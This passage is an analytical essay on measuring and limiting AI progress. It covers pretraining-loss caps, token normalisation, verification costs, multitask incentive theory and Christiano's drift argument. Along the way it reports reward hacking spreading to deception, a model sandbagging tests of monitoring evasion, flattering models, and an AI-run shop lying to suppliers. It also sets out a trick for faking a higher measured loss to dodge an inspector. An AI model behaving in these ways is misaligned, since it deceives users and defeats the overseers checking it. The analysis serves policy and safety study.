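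The third objection is a prediction about what developers would do, and it is plausible because companies under a limit on loss would have to improve their models in other ways. The danger is reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people in other settings. Developers could reduce this risk with better checks, but a limit on loss would not require them to do so.

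Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another point in Anthropic's reply, that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better methods. Suppose every company stops at a loss of 0.70 for a year, and researchers spend that year learning how to reach 0.60. The first model after the pause could then be a much bigger step than any before it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, considers this a basic fault of all limits on finished models. He would rather cap the compute companies can use, or make them wait before deploying a new model.

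### The measures Kaplan prefers

Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three are closer than pretraining loss to what people fear, but they are also harder to measure.

A score for overall capability includes the gains from reinforcement learning, but it is available only late in training and depends on sound benchmarks. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring may miss this ability if the model recognises the test and does badly on purpose. Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires an estimate of how fast the same researchers would have worked without it, and no company keeps a group of researchers without AI for comparison.

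Using several measures makes a limit harder to evade, because a developer must keep all of them within bounds at once. It also produces more false alarms. If each of three measures had a 10 per cent chance of stopping a harmless model, and the errors were independent, at least one would stop it 27 per cent of the time. Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements" besides perplexity, so the two men disagree more about which measure should come first than about whether to use several.

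### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise while loss stays the same, but they don't show how quickly this happens across the industry. Ivanov estimated the rate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

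Vladimir Ivanov measured each base model's loss on new text and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He then fitted the equation

score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The number c is the yearly rise in score among models with the same loss. It was 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent.

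If the same rate held under a limit, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months (16 to 34 months across the interval). Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and that half might even be the right amount.

The estimate comes from a period when companies were free to improve their base models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold under a limit. Companies would then move money and researchers into post-training, which would speed up progress at a fixed loss. But each post-training method may only be able to improve a fixed base model so far. The sample also leaves out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that such a limit is mainly meant for.

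Ivanov's data help answer one criticism of OpenAI's curve. OpenAI measures loss on code, and newer models train on more code, so a falling loss might reflect the extra code rather than general progress. Ivanov used code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, and all three gave similar results.

### Why two companies' losses are not comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Some code is more repetitive, so the same model would get a different loss on each company's code. oaoage reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the slopes of the loss curves.

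Companies also split text into tokens differently. David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper on variants of Goodhart's law, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token, even if its models predict text no better.

Suppose two companies' models assign the same probability, e⁻⁹⁰⁰, to the same file of 4,000 characters, so each has a total loss of 900. One company splits the file into 1,000 tokens and reports a loss of 0.90 per token, while the other splits it into 1,300 tokens and reports 0.69. A rule against loss below 0.70 per token would stop the second company but let the first keep lowering its loss, even though their models predict the file equally well.

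The remedy is to divide the loss by something that does not depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters. Both models then have a loss of 900/4,000, or 0.225, per character. Ivanov made a correction of this kind to compare models from different developers. OpenAI staff told Manheim that the adjustment was not hard.

### What a shared test text would require

A common limit would also require every company to measure its models on the same passages, with the same formatting and the same amount of preceding text. The passages could not have been in any model's training data, since a model that has memorised them will predict them almost perfectly. Ivanov used only text written after every model's training data ended.

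OpenAI's current test would not work, because it consists of confidential code that the company would not want to give to competitors. An independent body could instead collect new text and keep it secret. It would have to replace the text occasionally, because each use risks a leak. To keep the limit equally strict, it could test the same model on the old and new texts. If the model scored 0.75 on the old text and 0.81 on the new one, a limit of 0.70 would become roughly 0.76.

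The text must also be long enough to measure the average loss precisely. If the losses of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average over 10,000 independent tokens is 2/√10,000 = 0.02, as wide as the whole range from 0.68 to 0.70 that concerns Pachocki. With a million tokens it drops to 0.002. Tokens from the same file resemble one another, so a real test would need more tokens than this calculation suggests.

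### Checking a reported loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) observes that each company would score itself on its own code, and that OpenAI's essays on the subject name no outside verifier. An outsider who wanted to confirm a figure would need to run the test, or at least watch someone run it, on the base model as it was at the end of pretraining. They would also need proof that the company's finished product came from that model. A digital fingerprint of the parameters, recorded at each stage, could provide part of this proof.

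The outsider would also have to check whether the company had raised the loss on purpose. Developers usually compete to report a low loss, so existing checks mostly look for contamination, which makes the loss look too low. Under a limit on loss, developers would instead want it to look high. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

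A subtler trick would be to add a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary and always give it a tenth of the probability. Every correct token would then get nine tenths of its former probability, raising the loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would have a measured loss of 0.785, which would appear to be well above a minimum permitted loss of 0.70. The company could later remove the token to restore the original model. An inspector who could see the full list of probabilities would notice this at once, but a company could hide the same effect in less obvious ways.

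Manheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a particular text would be easy. An inspector with access to the model could test for it by training the model a little more on similar text. If this made the loss fall sharply, the company would have to explain why.

An inspector who had an accurate loss for one model would still need hardware records to check that the company had no better model elsewhere. Those records make compute checkable, so compute is useful for enforcing a limit on loss, even though it is a weaker guide to capability than loss is.

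Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports putting evaluators inside AI companies with the kind of access employees have in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and Kaplan's reply includes them too. They could observe a test of loss and see which models were in training. Their independence would depend on who chose and paid them, as with the auditors of hiring software.

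### What each company stands to gain

A limit stops the leading company first and lets the others catch up. OpenAI published losses well below those of its earlier models, so it might soon reach the limit it proposed. But a limit on pretraining loss would still let it continue with reinforcement learning, the method that took it from GPT-4o to o3. A per-token limit without Manheim's correction would also stop Anthropic at a weaker level of prediction than OpenAI.

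Anthropic would avoid that disadvantage under a limit on overall capability. If the industry adopted Anthropic's own index, the company would also help decide which abilities counted and how much. Amodei writes that Anthropic's strategy for improving the industry works better if it is the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, relies on reinforcement learning, so a limit that included its effects would restrict both companies.

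Compute thresholds favour developers that need the fewest operations to reach a given capability. A company that trains most of its models below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has little reason to ask for a lower one, while a company that relies on very large training runs would prefer a measure that also covers efficient competitors.

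## Why the same few measures become default targets

Developers already record the compute and loss of every model they train, which is one reason both are candidates for a limit. Most of the numbers in the other cases also came from existing records.

| Number | Existing record | Who computes it | Who can check it | What follows from a bad figure | How it parted from the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
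| Tests that code passes | Projects' own test files | A program | Anyone with the tests | Training makes such code rarer | Maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes |
| Bank balance of an AI-run shop | Bank statement | The bank or the simulator | The owner | A low rank | Lies to suppliers and unpaid refunds raised it |
| Cost of care, or diagnosis codes | Insurance claims | Software developers and insurers | Auditors with medical records | No extra care, or a smaller payment | Sicker patients got the same score; codes led to no treatment |
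| Clicks and viewing time | App logs | The platform | Outside auditors, for advertisements only | The post sinks in the feed | People saw political posts they wanted less |
| Resolved queries | Chat records | The seller | The buyer, except for silent customers | No charge | Customers who gave up counted as helped |
| Arrival of AGI | None | OpenAI, later with a panel | Nobody | Microsoft would keep its rights | The companies replaced it with dates |
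| Impact ratio | Hiring decisions and staff categories | A hired auditor | Anyone with the applicants' data | Nothing under the city's law | It ignores how well people do the job |
| Training compute or loss | Hardware and training logs | The developer | An auditor with access to the logs | Extra duties, or a proposed pause | Models improved at the same loss |

A default target is the measure people adopt when nobody argues for another. Five explanations might account for the defaults in the table: the record already existed, feedback came fast, the number let people compare unlike things, it protected somebody from blame, or it had become hard to change. Eight cases can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not how often people passed over other numbers with the same advantages.

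### Records that already existed

Using an existing record takes almost no extra work. Doctors already submit claims to get paid, and Intercom was counting resolutions long before it sold an AI agent. AGI is the only entry not based on an existing record, and the only one its users abandoned altogether.

But the same files usually contain several possible targets. The hospital software could have ranked patients by their chronic conditions instead of their cost. Facebook had counts of likes, comments and minutes, and chose how to combine them. A record can also go unused for years, as pretraining loss did before anyone proposed to limit it. And when enough money is at stake, people will start recording something they hadn't recorded before. Advertisers wanted to know whether an advertisement had appeared on the screen, so the industry worked out how to measure that.

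### Fast feedback

A training program needs a score for every attempt, so it can use only measures that produce one quickly. This is why unit tests became a default target, and it is much of the reason clicks did too.

Diagnosis codes suggest that the speed of results does not always explain why a measure becomes a default target. A code raises the insurer's payment in the following year, and an auditor may not look at it for several years after that. Insurers pursue codes anyway because they bring in so much money. Unlike a process that relies on trial and error, a company can plan for money that is a year away.

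Delay also matters less when old records already exist. The hospital software predicted a patient's future costs, but its developer did not have to wait for those costs to occur, because it could use records from previous years' patients as examples.

### Comparing unlike things

In 1998 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens analysed commensuration, the comparison of different things by a common metric. Price is the most familiar example. A government that knows what a hip operation and a mile of road cost can put both in one budget. Espeland and Stevens regarded commensuration as a form of power, because the choice of metric determines which differences count.

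Some people therefore refuse the metric. Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Yavapai people's land at Fort McDowell. Officials tried to weigh this loss against the dam's benefits, but many Yavapai replied that the land could not have a price.

Facebook's formula is a pure example of commensuration, which means measuring different things on one scale, because it counted one long comment as much as thirty likes. The impact ratio can be applied just as broadly, which helped it spread from hiring to loans and bail.

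Resolution rates are harder to explain this way. Sellers of customer-service agents all advertise them, but buyers can't compare them reliably because each seller defines a resolution differently and may leave out difficult queries. Buyers use the number of resolutions because they need some way to settle a monthly bill, and each bill involves only one seller.

### Protection from blame

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on their own judgement. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed detailed rules for weighing costs and benefits while rival agencies, railways and power companies were attacking its dams. French state engineers, who belonged to a secure elite, also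 calculated but kept more discretion.

Fear of blame may help explain why OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts. The test results were good, and a manager can defend good results more easily than a hunch. However, OpenAI has not said that anyone was worried about blame.

Engagement does not fit Porter's account well. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he had little need for a number to protect him, and the goals he set for time spent later became evidence against the company. Employers in New York also had reason to fear their impact ratios, which could help someone sue them. A number protects the people relying on it mainly when the result is favourable or when somebody else chose the standard.

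### The cost of changing a number

Once laws, contracts and software refer to a number, replacing it means changing all of them. New York's auditors must keep calculating impact ratios even though the federal agency that issued the four-fifths rule has rescinded it. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations remained in use after the presidential order that introduced it was revoked, because states had copied the figure.

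Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, lists five reasons why people might be unable to abandon a bad proxy:

- each organisation does better in the short term by keeping it;
- those who profit from it lobby against change;
- people honestly disagree about whether it does harm;
- society comes to depend on the systems that pursue it;
- the systems themselves resist correction.

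Clarke's example of the first is a police chief who realises that a target for reported crime has perverse effects. Dropping the target would probably raise the reported crime rate in the chief's department, and the chief's career would suffer.

Several of the eight numbers changed fairly easily. Facebook cut the weight of emoji reactions, YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, and Intercom redefined what it charges for, but each of these companies controlled its own number. OpenAI and Microsoft needed each other's consent to change the AGI condition, and they still rewrote it three times in seven years. The difficulty of changing a number can explain why it lasts once many parties rely on it, but not why they adopted it.

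### Why few employers try to improve the impact ratio

The impact ratio has nearly every advantage on the list. It can be calculated from existing records, it works for any kind of decision, and a city requires it by law. Yet employers show little sign of working to raise it, and most of those that researchers examined had not published one.

Diagnosis codes are slower and harder to check, but an industry searches for them. The obvious difference is that an insurer can earn more from each extra code, while the city's law gives an employer no financial reward for a better ratio.

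The five explanations therefore deal mostly with how a number becomes available and accepted. How hard people try to change it depends on what they gain by doing so. A platform sells more advertising when people stay longer, and the seller of a customer-service agent earns 99 cents from each resolution. Under a compute threshold, developers gain by keeping the number down, so they have a strong reason to find methods that need fewer operations.

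### A model of the cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) connects the choice of measures to the cost of checking work. In their model, AI makes measurable work very cheap, while people's capacity to check the results stays scarce.

They rank tasks from 0 for the easiest to automate to 1 for the hardest. In the simplest version, the cost of automating task i is

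c_A = i / K,

where K is the amount of computing power. A fuller version also lets knowledge reduce the cost. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the delay before the true result becomes known, and S is the expert's stock of experience. An experienced person can often foresee a result without waiting for it, so S reduces the cost.

Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10. A business will spend up to $500 to verify each task, and AI can do both tasks below for $2.

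| | Repair a program | Choose a site for a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the result is known | 6 minutes | 1 year |
| Delay in hours | 0.1 | 8,760 |
| Cost to verify | $1 | $87,600 |
| Within the $500 budget? | Yes | No |

The business can afford to verify any task with a delay of up to 50 hours, since $100 × 50 / 10 = $500. Doubling the expert's experience would only reduce the cost of verifying the shop's site to $43,800.

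The business could instead spend two days counting the people who walk past the site. The delay would then be 48 hours and the cost $480. But the number of passers-by is a proxy for a year's sales, so the business has made its decision checkable by measuring something different. Catalini and colleagues do not give this example, but their formula suggests why people with a limited budget so often choose quick proxies.

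### The verifiable share and the measurability gap

A firm will automate a task if c_A is below the wage, and can afford to verify it if c_H is below its budget. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks of equal size, and divide them by these two conditions:

| | People can afford to check | People cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheap enough | 40 ("safe industrial") | 40 ("runaway risk") |
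| AI is too expensive | 10 ("human artisan") | 10 ("pure tacit") |

The verifiable share is the proportion of all tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to check, which is 40 per cent here. The measurability gap is the share AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check, or 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points.

Catalini and colleagues point out that the gap can mislead because tasks that only people can do reduce it. If AI could do 80 tasks and people could check 80, but only 60 tasks were in both groups, the gap would be zero even though people couldn't check 20 of the tasks AI could do.

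Automation can also make checking more expensive. People gain experience by doing routine work, and AI takes the routine work first. In the model, experience settles at

S = (time on routine work + time on deliberate practice) / rate of loss.

If people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year, S settles at 0.6/0.1 = 6. If AI then reduces routine work to a tenth of their time, S falls to 2 and, at unchanged wages, every check costs three times as much. To keep S at 6, people would have to spend half their time practising.

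### Assumptions and evidence

Catalini and colleagues assume the formula for the cost of checking instead of fitting it to data. They also assume that more computing power lowers the cost of every automated task but does not directly help human checkers, so the prediction that the gap will widen follows largely from their assumptions. They can cite evidence for the loss of routine work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. This supports the claim that beginners are losing work, but does not yet show that there will be fewer good checkers later.

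Catalini and colleagues charge the full wage for the whole delay because they treat the expert as responsible for the outcome throughout. This seems too much, since nobody watches a shop for 8,760 hours. But even at 1 per cent of the wage, verification in the example would cost $876, well over the budget.

The more serious problem is that checking can be hard even when the delay is short and the reviewer is experienced. A customer-service agent's bill depends on what happened to customers who stopped replying. The delay is only a day, but no amount of experience lets a reviewer see whether a silent customer solved the problem. With AGI, the difficulty was that people could not agree on what to look for. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead makes the cost of a check depend on how thorough it is. In one of its examples, a check of thoroughness s has a cost of s + s²/2, so a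 half-thorough check costs 0.625 and a complete one 1.5. This formula is a theoretical assumption, but it is closer to reviewing code, where running the tests takes little effort and finding the remaining faults takes a maintainer's time.

Another AI system might be a cheaper checker. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks would create false confidence. In experiments that partly support this warning, false credit rose steadily with a weak model judge but stayed low and stable with a stronger one.

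Jack Clark, in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the paper's ideas but thought its economic theory seemed to be there more "for the performance of theory" than to support the argument. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* still described it as a working paper in June 2026. The paper's formulas help set out the problem, but their results are not forecasts.

### When a weak reward works best

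Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a reward for a measured task can draw effort away from an unmeasured one. The cos²θ model could not produce this result in the young reader's case, because her attention to the book was zero at every rate of pay and could not fall further.

One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is a teacher. Let t₁ be her effort on basic skills, which a test measures, and t₂ her effort on curiosity and independent thinking, which it does not. She gets satisfaction worth m from each unit of either, and the school pays her an extra b for each unit of t₁. Her effort costs her

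½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂,

where k, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the tasks compete. If k is 0, work on one makes the other no harder.

She adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals what she gets for it:

t₁ + kt₂ = m + b

t₂ + kt₁ = m

Solving the two equations gives

t₁ = m/(1 + k) + b/(1 − k²)

t₂ = m/(1 + k) − kb/(1 − k²).

A higher b therefore raises t₁ and, whenever k is above zero, lowers t₂. For every extra unit of effort on basic skills, the teacher gives up k units on the rest. If the two kinds of teaching are worth p₁ and p₂ per unit to the school, the best rate of pay is

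b = p₁ − kp₂,

as long as she still puts some effort into both. The table uses m = 1, k = ½ and p₁ = 1. The surplus is the value to the school plus the teacher's satisfaction, minus the cost of her effort.

| Pay for basic skills (b) | Effort on basic skills | Effort on the rest | Surplus if both are worth 1 | Surplus if the rest is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
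| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When the two kinds of teaching are equally valuable, the school should pay half of what basic skills are worth. When the unmeasured kind is worth twice as much as the measured kind, the school should pay a fixed salary, even though the test in this example is perfectly accurate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he pays attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If time spent on one comes entirely out of time for the other, any bonus for punctuality does harm and a fixed fee is best. This assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If that amount, the teacher's m, were zero, she would do no unmeasured teaching for a fixed salary to protect.

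Some evidence from firms fits the theory. Studies of American electronics companies found that the difficulty of measuring a salesperson's results best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents, who usually have stronger incentives. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. These are correlations, and employed staff differ from independent agents in other ways.

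Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how strong incentives at the bank Wells Fargo led branch managers, whose sales the bank measured daily, to open accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank made about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. Holmstrom advises considering all of a person's tasks before rewarding one of them. An employer can also split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed salary.

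### A weak incentive for a trained model

It is not obvious what a weak incentive would mean for a language model, which does not need a salary. Making the rewards smaller may have no effect. GRPO, the training method described earlier, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a developer halves every reward, the average and the standard deviation also halve, and the model learns exactly as before.

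A developer can weaken the incentive by stopping training earlier, or by giving the measured quantity less weight beside other rewards. A third way is to penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, where training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of one answer over another become

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β),

where d is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 per cent of its answers, and a flattering answer earns 0.5 more than an honest one. With a strong penalty (β = 1), training raises the share of flattering answers to about 15 per cent. With a weak one (β = 0.1), it raises the share to about 94 per cent.

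The model's earlier behaviour has the same role here as the teacher's satisfaction in her work. A model that has learned from good programmers' code may write clear comments even though no test rewards them. Light training is less likely to remove this habit, but it preserves bad habits just as well.

Rubric training gives an example of each effect. With the weaker judge, stopping earlier would have given a better model. Even with the stronger judge, the answers got worse in ways the criteria did not cover, much as the teacher neglects whatever the test leaves out. But measured and unmeasured work can also improve together. One recent improvement in coding models was mostly in code quality, which the tests do not measure. When k is negative, so that work on one task makes the other easier, the formula gives a stronger reward instead. And if the measure is the aim itself, as in finding the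 smallest hexagon that holds eleven others, a weak incentive only wastes effort.

### Drift towards easily measured goals

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) makes an argument about society as a whole that is similar to Holmstrom and Milgrom's about a teacher in one school. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps Bob much less in deciding whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because he has no quick result to judge by. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it will help people pursue goals with quick, measurable results more than goals like Bob's.

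Christiano expected people to notice and improve bad proxies at first. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning, and repairs would also depend on trial and error with measurable goals. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would lower complaints by suppressing them. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

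This described what might happen if researchers failed to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was for them to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that a partly successful outcome would not last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would quickly use it to build better systems and undo harms such as the pursuit of clicks, while people who had lost the power to do so would lose nearly everything else too.

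In the early days of computing, the mathematician George Dantzig used an optimisation method he had invented to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, but the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day, so he gave up and ate normally. People who have used computers since then have also generally stopped when the answers were absurd.

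But Dantzig could see the menu and refuse it. When hospital software ranked patients by cost, patients could not see that others with the same rank were healthier than they were, and the problem was discovered only when outside researchers obtained the records. Facebook's own data scientists found the problem with angry reactions, and the company fixed it. Christiano's drift is most likely where a bad result looks acceptable to the people who could change it.

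### Metrics that people adopt as their own values

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a process in which a person with rich and subtle values meets a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to use the simple version to make decisions. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the number of steps. Students can come to care about grades in the same way, and academics about citations.

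Value capture differs from Goodhart's law in that nobody has to cheat, and the person may be delighted with the result. Nguyen objects that a metric built for millions of users cannot fit one person's life, and that people who adopt it stop working out for themselves what they care about. He does not object to points themselves. He argues that in a game, people take on a clear and simple goal for an evening and then drop it.

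Suppose the girl whose grandmother pays her for reading minutes starts to choose books by how long they take to read. In the teacher's model, her satisfaction m has shifted towards the measured task. She would keep counting minutes even if her grandmother stopped paying, so it would be too late to fix the problem by weakening the reward.

The cases offer little direct evidence of such a change. Jonah Peretti of BuzzFeed saw which posts Facebook's formula rewarded and complained about it, so he was responding to the number without accepting it as a standard. To find value capture, a researcher would need to see what people pursue after the reward ends.

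### Whether AI makes more things measurable

Christiano's argument assumes that some important goals stay hard to measure, but AI may change that. Catalini and colleagues, despite their warnings, describe AI as a way to turn unstructured material into measurable data. Language models already grade customer conversations and medical advice, work that used to require a person.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes checks that are difficult only because nobody has invested in the tools from checks that depend on context, professional judgement or finding out what caused an outcome. Better tools should make the first kind easier, but may not do the same for the second. For example, a model can learn to recognise an unhelpful reply in a chat, but it cannot tell from the chat whether a promised refund arrived.

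When people know what a measure leaves out, measuring that too can help a great deal, as it did when the young reader's log also counted attention. But each new measure can also become a target.

Better checking tools also have to keep up with the number of tasks AI can do. In the economy of 100 tasks, AI could do 80 cheaply and people could afford to check 40 of those, which left 40 unchecked. If new tools let people check 60 but AI learns to do all 100, 40 still go unchecked.
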